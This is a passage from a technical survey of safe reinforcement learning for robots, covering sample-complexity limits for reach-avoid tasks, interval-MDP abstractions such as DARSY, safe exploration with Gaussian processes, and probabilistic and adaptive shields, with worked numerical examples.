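If q is one in a billion and the learner has a million samples, the chance that it has seen a gate open is at most 0.1 per cent. If it hasn't seen one open, its data look the same in both warehouses, so it has to choose the same policy for both. If that policy turns left with probability x, it succeeds with probability x in one warehouse and 1 − x in the other. At least one of these probabilities is no more than 0.5, although the best policy for each warehouse succeeds with probability 1. More samples would help with this q, but for any fixed number of samples there is a smaller q for which the learner is just as unlikely to see a gate open.

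Alur and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for the requirement to stay safe for ever, and note that the proof can be modified for reaching a target. Their definition of a PAC guarantee is more lenient, because the learner may output up to N bad policies, at any time. The proof therefore has to show that a learner can output more than N. It uses two environments in which no policy is good in both, so among any 2N + 1 policies, at least N + 1 are bad in the same environment. The rare event is made so unlikely that the first 2N + 1 samples almost certainly don't contain it. Unlike the theorem on reward translation, this result applies to every learning algorithm, whether or not it uses rewards.

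Yang, Littman and Carbin independently determined exactly which requirements in linear temporal logic have a PAC algorithm. This logic is a formal language for statements such as "stay out of U until you reach T". According to Alur and colleagues' summary, a PAC algorithm exists if and only if, for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine whether it meets the requirement. Reaching the bay safely within 1,000 steps satisfies this condition. Without a deadline the requirement does not, because a robot that is still waiting at step H may yet arrive. In the corridor example, a deadline of 1,000 steps makes the choice of gate unimportant, since even the correct gate has only a one in a million chance of opening in time.

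This is consistent with the proofs that Q-learning converges, which establish that the policy will eventually be good but not how many samples that takes. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) place the recent method of Palasamudram and colleagues in the same category because its guarantee is also asymptotic.

### Knowledge that restores a guarantee

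A guarantee becomes possible again if the designer knows more about the environment. One option is a lower limit, p_min, on the probability of every possible transition. A learner that tries an action m times then misses any given transition with probability at most (1 − p_min)^m. At p_min = 0.001, this falls to 1 per cent after 4,603 tries. If a gate has stayed shut for that many tries, the learner can treat it as permanently shut, with a 1 per cent risk of being wrong. Alur and colleagues also cite a PAC algorithm by Fu and Topcu that has to know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Knowing this would solve the corridor problem immediately, because only one gate can open.

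The designer may instead know the expected time before a run settles into its long-run behaviour. The sample bound of Wagner and colleagues, described in the section on constrained problems, depends on it. In the corridors, this time is 1/q, or a billion steps.

A limit on the average length of successful runs also works. If successful runs under the best policy take L steps on average, at most a fraction L/H of them take H steps or longer, so a deadline of H = L/ε lowers the probability of success by at most ε. The learner can then use any algorithm with a guarantee for deadlines. If L is 50 and ε is 0.01, for example, the deadline is 5,000 steps. The guarantee depends on how well the designer knows L. If the true average is 5,000 steps, the same deadline could exclude many of the successful runs.

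### Proving that a given policy arrives

Checking a policy looks easier than finding one. Akshay and colleagues fix the policy and ask whether samples are enough to prove that it reaches the target with probability 1. Their proof is a function V that assigns each state a non-negative rank. From any state outside the target, the average rank after one step must be at least a fixed amount below the current rank. Since ranks can't fall below zero, the run must reach the target with probability 1.

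The expected number of steps remaining to the target is a function of this kind. If each attempt to enter the bay succeeds with probability 0.5, the expected number is 2. After one attempt, it is 0 or 2 with equal probability, an average of 1.

No fixed number of samples is enough, on their own, to confirm such a function. In Akshay and colleagues' example, a run moves from a first state to a second, and from there to the target with a small probability at each step. If that probability is 0.001, the learner needs about 3,000 samples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the transition. If it is one in a million, the learner needs about 3 million. Until the transition appears, the data are equally consistent with an environment where the target can't be reached. Akshay and colleagues conclude that certificates can't be learned or checked with a guarantee. A learner could still guess correctly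 here, because ranks of 2, 1 and 0 work for any probability above zero, but it couldn't tell that the guess was right.

If p_min is known, however, the learner can estimate the transition probabilities, compute the expected number of steps V in the estimated model, and use V as the rank in the real environment. If the errors in the estimates add up to at most η and the highest rank is B, the average next rank in the real environment differs from the estimate by at most Bη. V therefore still falls by at least 1 − Bη per step on average, and the proof remains valid if η is below 1/B.

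To ensure this in advance, Akshay and colleagues require

η < (p_min/2)^D / D

where D is the number of steps on the shortest path to the target from the state farthest away. With p_min = 0.1 and D = 2, η has to be below 0.00125. With D = 10, it has to be below 10⁻¹⁴, which no realistic amount of data could achieve.

The condition is much stricter than necessary, at least in their seven small test environments. They changed the transition probabilities slightly and checked whether V still worked. It did in all seven, although η was below 1/B in only four. In an environment with 100 states, one rare transition raised B to 10,667, so the theorem required η below 0.0001. The actual η was 0.01, and V still fell by at least 0.958 per step. These tests concern reaching a target with certainty, without an unsafe set. Akshay and colleagues leave reach-avoid problems to future work.

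The guarantees in this section so far are for finite state spaces. In a continuous space, the robot will almost never try an action 4,603 times in exactly the same state, so samples from one state have to count as evidence about its neighbours. This requires an assumption about how much neighbouring states can differ.

### Replacing the space with a grid

The usual assumption is a known Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast a function can change. In *Formal Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Space MDPs via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Lavaei, Somenzi and colleagues (2020) assume one for the transition density. They divide the state space into cells, choose a representative point in each, and treat the robot as always being at the representative point of its cell. This gives an abstraction, a finite MDP whose states are the cells.

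For any policy that chooses actions by cell, the success probability in the abstraction differs from the one in the continuous system by at most

error = N × d × K × A

where N is the number of steps allowed, d is the largest distance between two points in a cell, K is the Lipschitz constant and A is the size of the region that matters for the task. Moving the robot to the representative point changes the density of the next state by at most K × d at any point. Adding this up over the region gives the factor A, and each step adds a new error, which gives the factor N. Schmid and colleagues' bound on lost safety has the same four factors.

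In one of their examples, a heater has to keep a room between 19 and 21 °C for ten steps. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.316 °C, and at most 97.8 per cent of the current temperature carries over to the next step. For linear systems with normally distributed noise, Lavaei and colleagues give a formula for K that already adds up the change over all next states, so the factor A is not needed:

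K = 2 × 0.978 / (0.316 × √(2π)) ≈ 2.47

With cells 0.01 °C wide, the error is 10 × 0.01 × 2.47 = 0.247. The best policy in the abstraction succeeds there with probability 0.975, so it succeeds in the real room with probability at least 0.73.

| Cell width | Cells | Error bound | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 °C | 200 | 0.247 | 0.73 |
| 0.02 °C | 100 | 0.494 | 0.48 |
| 0.05 °C | 40 | 1.234 | 0 |

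Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 5,000 cells. That is easy for one state variable, but a robot has several. If each of n variables has a range of 2 and a cell diameter of 0.01 is still sufficient, the side of a cell has to shrink to 0.01/√n, and the number of cells is (200√n)^n.

| State variables | Cells |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200 |
| 2 | 80,000 |
| 3 | 42 million |
| 4 | 26 billion |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ |

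The formula for K also has the noise in its denominator, so the bound gets worse as the system becomes more predictable and is infinite when there is no noise. In a traffic example with much larger noise, where only 39 per cent of the current traffic density carries over, the error at the same numerical cell width is just 0.016.

Lavaei and colleagues avoid having the learner build the abstraction by rounding each observed state to the representative point of its cell and running ordinary Q-learning on the result. If the algorithm converges, its policy is within twice the error bound of the best policy for the continuous system. They describe this as the first convergence guarantee for reinforcement learning in uncountable state spaces.

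However, the guarantee doesn't specify how many samples are needed, and a finer grid needs more. After a million episodes on the room problem, Q-learning estimated its own success probability at 0.970 with cells 0.01 °C wide and 0.978 with cells 0.1 °C wide. The second estimate exceeds 0.975, the highest success probability any policy can achieve in that abstraction, so the learner's estimate is not a safe lower bound. For a car with seven state variables, Lavaei and colleagues replaced the grid with an actor-critic method using neural networks, for which they had no convergence guarantee.

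### Learning intervals from samples

A different approach estimates a range for each transition probability and plans for the worst values in those ranges. Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025) do this in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, using only observed transitions and a Lipschitz constant L for the dynamics. If two runs start a distance r apart, with the same action and the same noise, they are at most L × r apart one step later. The learner does not need to know the transition density or the individual noise values.

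For a fixed set of actions, the method works as follows:

1. Divide the space into cells, so that each cell lies either entirely inside or entirely outside T, and likewise for U.
2. For each cell and action, collect M observed transitions that start in the cell.
3. Around each observed next state, draw a ball that contains every place the robot could have reached from elsewhere in the cell with the same noise. Its radius is L times the distance from the sample's starting point to the farthest point of the cell.
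4. For each possible next cell, count the balls that lie entirely inside it and the balls that touch it.
5. Convert the lower count into a lower limit on the transition probability and the higher count into an upper limit. The conversion uses the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way of estimating a proportion from a sample.

The result is an interval MDP, a finite model in which each transition has a range of probabilities.

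The upper limit on a transition's probability stays above zero even when no ball touches the cell. With M samples, the limit is then 1 − (β′/2)^(1/M), where β′ is the permitted chance that an interval is wrong. Nazeri and colleagues set β′ to 0.05/10,000, so a transition that never occurs in 1,000 samples may still have a probability of up to 1.3 per cent. With 100,000 samples, the limit falls to 0.013 per cent.

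To plan with the intervals, the computer treats the transition probabilities as the choice of an opponent:

w(cell) = max over actions of min over permitted probabilities of the average of w(next cell)

with w equal to 1 in T and 0 in U. The minimum is easy to find. The opponent first gives every next cell its lower limit, then assigns the remaining probability to the worst cells first, up to their upper limits. Suppose an action can lead to three places:

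| Next cell | w | Permitted probability | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading bay | 1 | 0.70 to 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Aisle | 0.6 | 0.10 to 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Stairwell | 0 | 0 to 0.02 | 0.02 |

The lower limits add up to 0.80. Of the remaining 0.20, the opponent can send 0.02 to the stairwell and 0.15 to the aisle, and has to send the last 0.03 to the bay. The action is therefore worth 0.73 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.88.

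As before, a computation that starts from 0 everywhere outside T approaches its answer from below, so the designer can stop it at any time and still have a lower bound.

### What the two probabilities mean

The final statement contains two probabilities, as in "with confidence 95 per cent, the robot succeeds with probability at least 0.88". The 0.88 accounts for noise in future runs, and the 95 per cent accounts for chance in the data collected. If many teams each collected a dataset and applied the method, at least 95 per cent of them would get a bound that is true for their policy. The others might have a policy that succeeds at a rate below their bound, and they would not necessarily be able to tell from their data.

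To reach 95 per cent confidence overall, the method divides the permitted 5 per cent chance of error among all the intervals, which is why β′ was so small. Requiring higher confidence raises the limits relatively little. At 1,000 samples, reducing the overall chance of error from 5 per cent to 0.05 per cent raises the upper limit on the probability of an unseen transition from 1.3 to 1.7 per cent.

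These guarantees hold without a deadline. They are consistent with the impossibility theorem because the method guarantees a valid lower bound, not a nearly optimal policy. In the corridor example, the data contain no case of either gate opening, so the lower limit on that probability is 0. The method therefore guarantees only that the success probability is at least 0 in both corridors, which is true but doesn't help the robot choose between them.

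Nazeri and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that has to reach a goal in a maze, with two state variables and no deadline. They used 200 million samples and 144 cells. Building the model took about 72 minutes, and finding the best policy took under a second.

The method gave no useful bound when each cell had a single set of balls. Two cars that start a metre apart remain a metre apart under the same input and noise, so L is at least 1. Each ball is then at least as wide as the cell it started from and almost never fits inside another cell of that size, so nearly every lower limit is 0. Nazeri and colleagues solved this by dividing each cell into four or nine sub-cells, which makes the balls smaller, and letting the car use a different input in each sub-cell. With nine sub-cells, even 200 million samples in total leave only about 1,300 for each sub-cell and input.

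### DARSY

In *DARSY*, Badings, Gracia and colleagues (2026) turned this approach into a general software tool with public source code. The tool takes a simulator, a Lipschitz constant and a task, and returns a policy with a guaranteed success probability.

DARSY changes the method by first using a small batch of samples to pick out the plausible next cells for each cell and action, then estimating the intervals from a separate batch. It counts anything outside the plausible cells as failure, which keeps the bound valid and leaves far fewer intervals to estimate.

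It can also compute intervals for blocks of neighbouring cells. A ball that straddles two cells lies inside neither, but may lie inside a block that contains both. And if samples rarely reach a block, the block gets one small upper limit instead of a separate one for every cell. The opponent then has less freedom to move probability to bad cells.

The table gives the guaranteed success probability for five reach-avoid tasks, with an overall confidence of 99.9 per cent. Sample numbers are for each combination of cell and action.

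| Task | State variables | 1,000 samples, blocks | 10,000 samples, blocks | 100,000 samples, blocks | 100,000 samples, no blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a motor | 2 | 0.916 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Car on a hill | 2 | 0.059 | 0.772 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| Pendulum, normal noise | 2 | 0.000 | 0.146 | 0.743 | 0.622 |
| Room temperature | 1 | 0.000 | 0.251 | 0.738 | 0.000 |
| Steered car | 3 | 0.367 | 0.918 | 0.991 | 0.991 |

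Blocks make a large difference for the pendulum and the room, but almost none elsewhere. The number of samples matters much more. The car on a hill has a weak engine, so it has to rock back and forth many times to reach the top. Even the policy from 1,000 samples succeeded in all 1,000 simulated runs, although its guarantee was only 0.059.

A short calculation explains most of that gap. The model of the car has over 32 million transitions, so each interval can have only a tiny chance of error. Even if none of 10,000 samples leaves the plausible cells, the probability of leaving them could still be about 0.25 per cent per step. Over 100 steps, this alone lowers the guarantee to 0.78. The same calculation gives 0.08 for 1,000 samples and 0.975 for 100,000, close to the values in the table. A task with ten times as many steps would need about ten times as many samples per cell for the same guarantee.

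With 250,500 cells, three actions and 100,000 samples for each cell-action pair, DARSY simulates about 75 billion transitions for the car on a hill. A laptop did this in 17 minutes without blocks, but a physical robot that issues ten commands a second would need nearly 240 years. In these experiments DARSY also started every sample from the centre of a cell, so it needs a simulator that it can reset to any state, including states next to the stairwell. The guarantee then applies to the simulator, and carries over to the warehouse only if the simulator is accurate. Badings and colleagues say the technique would also work with a fixed set of real measurements that meet the same statistical conditions.

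The user has to supply the Lipschitz constant, so the dynamics are not completely unknown either. If the supplied value is too small, the balls are too small and the guarantee can be false. Badings and colleagues list several ways to obtain the constant, from expert knowledge to estimation from data, but estimation needs further assumptions about smoothness. No such constant exists if an arbitrarily small change in position can cause a jump in the next state, as when a wheel either clears a kerb or bounces off it.

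The largest benchmark had four state variables. With 100,000 samples per cell and action, its model probably needed more than the laptop's 24 GB of memory, and building it with blocks took 83 minutes.

### Lowering cost without losing the guarantee

DARSY maximises the probability of success without optimising reward. Riccardi, Badings and colleagues (April 2026) added a cost to the problem in *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization*. They look for a policy with a low expected cost among those that succeed with at least a stated probability.

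In an ordinary abstraction, each action stands for one exact input, such as a motor torque of 0.5. Riccardi and colleagues let each action stand for a range of inputs, such as 0.4 to 0.6. They widen the probability intervals to cover every starting point in the cell and every input in the range. The worst-case computation then gives a success probability that holds whichever inputs the robot picks from the ranges.

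At run time, the robot uses this freedom to reduce cost. At each step it looks up the permitted range for its cell, predicts the next three to five steps with a simplified model of the dynamics, and applies the permitted input with the lowest predicted cost. Errors in the simplified model can raise the cost but can't affect the guarantee. If the optimisation fails, the robot can apply any input in the range.

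The range also prevents the robot from putting off its arrival for ever, as it would in the scanning loop. If the permitted inputs allowed this, the worst-case success probability would be 0, so an abstraction with a guarantee above 0 must exclude it.

The table gives results for three simulated systems. The cost combines distance from the goal with control effort, averaged over 100 runs.

| System | Half-width of input range | Guaranteed success | Average cost |
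|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill | 0 | 0.991 | 192.8 |
| | 0.1 | 0.987 | 91.0 |
| | 0.2 | 0.744 | 92.4 |
| Cart with a motor | 0 | 0.999 | 141.2 |
| | 0.5 | 0.898 | 124.8 |
| Steered car | 0 and 0 | 0.997 | 1,771 |
| | 0.15 and 0.3 | 0.992 | 1,730 |
| | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.121 | 1,909 |

The cost for the car on a hill falls by 53 per cent, while the guaranteed success probability falls by less than half a percentage point. The baseline policy ignores cost, so part of this reduction comes from considering cost at all. The steered car's cost falls by only 2 per cent, and a slightly wider range reduces its guarantee from 0.992 to 0.121. Riccardi and colleagues recommend widening the range until just before such a drop, which the designer has to find by building several abstractions.

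The method first chooses the sequence of ranges with the highest guaranteed probability of success and then reduces cost within them, so it may miss the lowest-cost policy that meets the requirement. In the example with two routes to the bay, it would send the robot round the shelves, where the success probability is 0.99, even if the designer required only 0.90 and the short route had a much lower cost.

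The method is also slow. Each decision for the car on a hill took about seven seconds on a laptop, and the difficulty of the optimisation grows exponentially with the number of cells. The experiments used known dynamics, so their guarantees don't involve a confidence level. For systems where the probabilities are hard to calculate, Riccardi and colleagues suggest estimating the intervals from samples, but the guarantees would then need a confidence level again.

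## Keeping the agent safe while it is still learning

An agent that succeeds on 99 per cent of runs may have crashed thousands of times during training. In a real warehouse, those crashes can damage the robot or injure someone. Safe exploration is the study of how an agent can learn without such failures, or with a limited number of them.

Without prior knowledge, no method can keep an agent safe while it learns. Suppose a robot has to choose between two cells that it has never seen, one of which is a hole. By the same argument as for the two corridors in the previous section, whatever policy the robot follows, it falls with probability at least 0.5 in one of the two possible warehouses. It can avoid the choice by standing still, but then it learns nothing.

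Methods differ in what the designer has to know in advance.

| Method | Prior knowledge | What the agent can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious expansion | a safe starting area, how the robot moves, how quickly danger can increase with distance | where the danger is, the reward |
| Rollout shield | an exact simulator and a fallback policy | the reward |
| Set-based shield, barrier function | a model with limits on its errors | the reward |
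| Probabilistic shield | all transition probabilities that affect safety | the reward |
| Adaptive shield | which transitions are possible | their probabilities, the reward |
| Safe reach-avoid learning | a low-risk action wherever danger is near, a limit on the length of runs | the transition probabilities |

### Expanding from a safe area

In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) study a robot that knows exactly how it moves but not which states are dangerous. The robot can take a noisy measurement of the unknown margin h wherever it stands. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, starts in a small area where h is known to be negative (safe, with the signs used here) and enlarges it step by step.

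This only works if h is smooth, so that a measurement in one state says something about its neighbours. SafeMDP represents h by a Gaussian process, a statistical model that turns a few measurements into a mean μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s) for every state. The standard deviation is small near a measurement and grows with distance. The algorithm takes h(s) to lie in the interval μ(s) ± √β σ(s), where β sets the level of caution, and keeps the tightest limits found so far. If u(s) is the upper limit, d(s, s′) the distance between two states and L a Lipschitz constant for h, each round has four steps:

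1. Mark a state s as safe if u(s′) + L × d(s, s′) ≤ 0 for some state s′ in the current safe area.
2. Add a marked state to the area only if the robot can reach it in one step from the area and can return to the area through marked states.
3. Find the states in the area where a favourable measurement would allow the robot to mark new states.
4. Drive to the one with the widest interval, by the shortest safe path, and measure h there.

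Suppose L is 0.2 per metre. If the upper limit u is −0.5 in some state, every state within 2.5 m is safe. If noise leaves u at −0.1, the distance is only 0.5 m, and on a grid of 1 m cells the robot can't mark any new cells as safe. But if the lower limit there is −0.9, a better measurement might extend the distance to 4.5 m, so the state is worth another visit. The algorithm stops when the intervals in step 3 are narrower than a chosen accuracy ε.

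The way back in step 2 matters because a robot can roll down a ramp it is too weak to climb. Each state on the way down may be safe, but the robot has no safe action left at the bottom.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot never enters an unsafe state. With the same probability, after finitely many measurements the area contains every state that any method could certify with accuracy ε. The intervals have to be very wide for this. The theorem sets

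β = 2B + 300 I_t log³(t/δ)

where B limits how rough h can be and I_t measures how much t measurements can reveal about it. Even with I_t = 1 and the first term left out, after 100 measurements and with δ = 0.05 the interval extends 363 standard deviations to each side. In their experiment they set β to 2, which gives 1.4 standard deviations. If the statistical model is right, h then exceeds its upper limit in about 8 per cent of cases, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem's guarantee.

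Turchetta and colleagues tested their method on a height map of Mars, 120 by 70 metres, with a hill that the simulated rover couldn't climb and a crater that it couldn't leave. The rover had to avoid climbing slopes steeper than 25 degrees, but didn't know the heights in advance. In 525 measurements, it explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area without an unsafe action. Without the check for a way back, the rover soon got stuck. Without the safety check, it crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe action, as did a rover that moved at random. A rover that simply measured wherever it was most uncertain stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

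The method would fail at a stairwell if the robot measured only the floor's height, because the floor is level right up to the edge. The robot needs a measurement that changes before the danger starts. The guarantee also fails if L is too small, or if wheel slip can carry the robot outside the area. The robot will never reach a loading bay that lies behind a strip it can't certify, or one with a one-way gate, even though a reach-avoid task doesn't require a way back from the target.

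### Earning reward in the certified area

SafeMDP only explores. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) adds a discounted reward that the robot also has to learn. Its algorithm, SNO-MDP, first expands the safe area as SafeMDP does, then maximises return inside it. SNO-MDP gives each state the highest reward consistent with the robot's measurements, which encourages the robot to visit states whose reward is uncertain.

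Certifying the whole area first wastes time if the best rewards are close to the start. Wachi and Sui test whether expanding the certified area further could increase the reward. They treat every state that might prove safe as safe, and assign the highest plausible reward to states outside the certified area and the lowest to states inside. If the best policy under these assumptions stays inside from every certified state, the robot stops expanding the area. They prove that the final policy is still close to the best one. A second version, which weights each uncertain state by its probability of being safe, lacks this proof but does slightly better in practice.

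They also tested the method on Mars terrain, with a randomly generated reward and γ = 0.9. The table gives the reward over the whole episode, as a share of what a rover with full knowledge would receive.

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| Early stop, weighted by probability | 0.81 |
| Early stop | 0.78 |
| Earlier method that explores and collects reward together | 0.59 |
| Full expansion first | 0.49 |
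| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

None of the methods took an unsafe action, although Wachi and Sui also set β to 2. Learning safely therefore reduced the rover's reward by about a fifth with an early stop and by about half without one.

### Shields that check each action

A shield lets the agent use any learning algorithm and steps in only when a proposed action would lose safety. Hsu and colleagues describe one that relies on a simulator and a fallback policy, such as the reach-avoid policy they train. At each step:

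1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The simulator computes the next state.
3. From there, the simulator runs the fallback policy until it reaches the target, enters the unsafe set or runs out of time.
4. If the fallback reaches the target safely, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the fallback's action.

If the simulator is exact and the fallback succeeds from the starting state, it also succeeds from every later state. The shield approves an action only if the simulated fallback succeeds from the resulting state, and each fallback action continues a run that has already succeeded in simulation. A learned value function, by contrast, can approve a state from which the fallback fails. If the fallback is weak, the shield blocks actions that a better fallback could have recovered from.

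When outcomes vary, one simulated run isn't enough to check that an action is safe, so a set-based shield computes a set that contains every state the robot could reach, given limits on disturbances and model errors. It approves an action only if the whole set stays clear of obstacles until the robot has stopped or reached the target. Suppose the robot drives at 2 m/s and its brakes deliver between 0.9 and 1.1 m/s². It stops within 1.82 to 2.22 m, so the shield starts braking 2.22 m from an obstacle. Like other worst-case methods, the shield can't handle unbounded noise.

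A control barrier function b gives a test that needs no long simulation. It is positive only where the robot is safe, and the shield requires

b(s′) ≥ (1 − α) b(s)

for some α between 0 and 1. After t steps b is then at least (1 − α)^t times its starting value, so it stays positive. For a robot approaching the pedestrian walkway, b can be the distance to the walkway minus the stopping distance. At 2 m/s, with brakes that deliver 1 m/s², b is 1 at a distance of 3 m. With α = 0.1 and ten commands a second, b has to be at least 0.9 after the next step. Driving on at full speed would lower it to 0.8, so the shield makes the robot brake at about half strength. A rollout shield would let it drive at full speed for almost another metre. The difficulty is to find a b for which an acceptable action always exists.

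### A risk budget in the state

A shield that requires certain success would block both routes to the bay. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) allows a limited risk. Its method maximises discounted return while keeping the probability of entering U at or below d, and guarantees that every policy the agent tries during training also meets this limit.

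They first compute β(s), now the lowest probability of ever entering U from state s under any policy. Ordinary value iteration approaches this number from below and would understate the risk, so they use a variant that gives an upper bound. They then add a number q to the state, the risk that the agent may still take. It starts at d. When the agent chooses an action a, it also assigns a budget q′(s′) to every possible next state s′, under two conditions:

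the average of q′(s′), weighted by P(s′ | s, a), is at most q

q′(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′

Suppose the risk budget q is 0.05 and the robot is about to turn into an aisle. With probability 0.8 the aisle is empty and the robot can avoid all risk. With probability 0.2 people are in it and the lowest possible risk is 0.1. The robot has to reserve 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for the second case. It can use the other 0.03 in the empty aisle, where q becomes 0.03/0.8 = 0.0375, enough for a slightly risky short cut. Or it can assign the whole budget to the busy aisle, where q becomes 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. If the starting budget were 0.01, the shield would not allow the turn, because the robot needs at least 0.02.

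Safety follows from the two conditions. The first keeps the average budget over all runs at or below d. The second ensures that a run that enters U has a budget of 1, because β is 1 there, and that no budget is below 0. The average is therefore at least the share of runs that have entered U, so this share can't exceed d.

The shield doesn't exclude the best policy either. The agent can follow any policy that meets the limit by setting each budget to the policy's remaining risk at that point, which satisfies both conditions. The agent can also choose at random between two actions if the first condition holds on average, so it can still toss a coin between the short and long routes. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the best policy under the shield solves the original problem if β is exact. If the shield uses an upper bound on β, the best policy under it comes arbitrarily close to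 solving the problem as the bound improves, provided some policy has a risk below d. This policy depends only on the state and the remaining budget, although the best policy for this kind of problem generally depends on the run's history.

The designer has to know every transition probability that affects safety, but doesn't need to know the reward. In a Pac-Man game, for example, the shield's model must include how the ghost moves but can leave out where the coins are. Even without the coins, the model had more than 100,000 states.

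Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield with PPO on six simulated tasks, with limits from 0.001 to 0.05. The shield kept the agent within the limit throughout training on every task, and on the four grid mazes the agent reached or nearly reached the highest possible reward. Constrained policy optimisation and a Lagrangian version of PPO learned to stay within the limit but earned clearly less reward. The shield slowed learning most when the direct path led through lava and the agent had to find a way round.

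The agent may still crash in up to a fraction d of the training runs. The theorem also requires finitely many states and actions, so a continuous warehouse would first have to be abstracted into a finite model with an upper bound on risk.

### Learning the probabilities behind the shield

If the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities, the agent can estimate them while it learns. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the designer knows which transitions are possible. The agent counts the transitions it observes, computes an interval for each probability, and rebuilds the shield every 1,000 episodes.

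The shield allows an action if, under the worst probabilities in the intervals, the agent can still stay safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 0.95. If no action passes, it allows those whose probability of staying safe is within 0.01 of the highest. The shield does not account for risk already taken, so an action that carries a 5 per cent risk of a crash now and none afterwards passes at every step. Taking such an action 100 times would lead to a crash with probability 0.994, which a risk budget prevents.

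At first the intervals are wide and almost every action looks dangerous. The shield keeps the agent away from actions it hasn't tried, so their intervals never narrow, even if the actions are safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5 per cent of steps and pick any action at random. This gives up a hard guarantee, since a run of 100 steps contains five such steps on average. Their default intervals also have no statistical guarantee. A version with guaranteed intervals needed more data, and its estimates sometimes stayed too imprecise to be useful.

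They tested the method on five simulated tasks with 202 to 2,000 states. On most of them, it had about as many violations during training as a shield that knew the true probabilities. In one task, a craft earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that it must not fall into. Without a shield, the final policy earned 30.35 but failed on 99.2 per cent of runs. With a shield that knew the true probabilities, it earned 19.86 and failed on 4.5 per cent. The adaptive shield had a similar failure rate but earned less than half as much. Its results depended strongly on how far ahead it looked.

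| Steps ahead | Reward | Runs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

Cautious estimates don't always make the policy safer. In a task where one aircraft has to avoid another, the final policy failed on 8.3 per cent of runs, above the 5 per cent used in the shield's test. The agent had found an imperfect route early and visited it often, so the route's intervals were narrow and it looked safer than the alternatives. The shield then kept the agent on that route, although a safer one might have existed.

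### Safe learning for a reach-avoid task

A statistical guarantee for learned probabilities is possible if the designer knows a safe way to start. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problems with Entropy Regularization*, Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2026) minimise the expected cost until the robot reaches the target, while keeping the probability of entering the unsafe set before the target at most d. A robot that enters the unsafe set can still continue to the target, and its costs still count.

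The safety guarantee assumes that every run reaches the target within T steps, whatever the agent does. The designer must also know, for every state next to the unsafe set, an action whose risk is at most d/T. If the agent always takes this action in those states, the total risk is at most T × d/T = d. The agent can try other actions, but only rarely. For example, if d = 0.05 and T = 50, the risk limit per step is 0.001, and an agent with a known action whose risk is 0.0005 may try something else on one step in 2,000.

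The agent starts with this baseline policy. Before each episode, it estimates the transition probabilities from its data and solves an optimisation problem to find a new policy. It calculates cost using the most favourable probabilities the data allow, which encourages exploration. To stay safe, it adds three times the estimation error to the estimated risk. If no policy passes this stricter test, it keeps the baseline. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the learned policies have a risk of at most d.

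The first version of the algorithm solves a linear program, whose solution always lies at a corner of the set of permitted policies. A small change in the estimates can move the solution to a different corner, so the policy can change abruptly from one episode to the next. The second version adds an entropy term, which rewards spreading probability over several actions and makes the solution change smoothly with the estimates.

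The entropy term also improves the bound on regret, the total extra cost compared with the best permitted policy. With S states, A actions and K episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is

S × √(A T³ K)

The bound for the first version is larger by a factor of 1/(d − d₀), where d is the limit on risk and d₀ is the baseline's risk. That factor is 20 if the limit is 0.10 and the baseline's risk is 0.05. Even the better bound is loose. With 100 states, 4 actions, T = 50 and costs of at most 1 per step, it gives no useful guarantee for the average episode until the agent has completed about two million episodes.

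Mazumdar and colleagues tested both versions on an example with five states and d = 0.5. Both stayed within the limit throughout, and the entropy version had lower regret and varied less. The best policy enters the unsafe state on half of all runs, because the riskier action gives more reward. Its expected cost is lower than the baseline's (−0.40 compared with −0.23), so an agent that always followed the baseline would miss about 40 per cent of the available reward.

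Mazumdar and colleagues derive the assumption about T from the fact that every run eventually ends, but that fact doesn't imply a fixed limit on the number of steps. In the aisle beside the stairwell, "forward" leaves the robot in place with probability 0.15, so no number of steps is certain to be enough. The assumption also rules out a robot that can park, so the theorem guarantees safety only for tasks in which the robot is certain to arrive. Mazumdar and colleagues leave large and continuous state spaces to future work.

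### Blocked progress and dependence on the shield

A shield can keep a robot safe but stop it from doing its job. A parked robot passes every safety check. Even the rollout shield, which checks that the fallback can reach the bay, lets the agent put off going there forever. A deadline would prevent this, as in the scanning loop.

Uncertainty about the environment makes the problem worse. In one of Brorholt and colleagues' tasks, an ant has to walk round a predator to reach its goal. When they rebuilt the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000, the average reward fell from 5.27 to −10.74. In this task and the gravity task, an agent whose random steps also had to pass the shield stopped exploring once it knew one acceptable route, and missed better ones. Besides allowing unshielded random steps, they suggest starting with the most favourable probabilities in the intervals and becoming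 stricter later, which moves more of the risk to the start of training. The risk-budget shield avoids the trade-off only because the designer already knows the probabilities.

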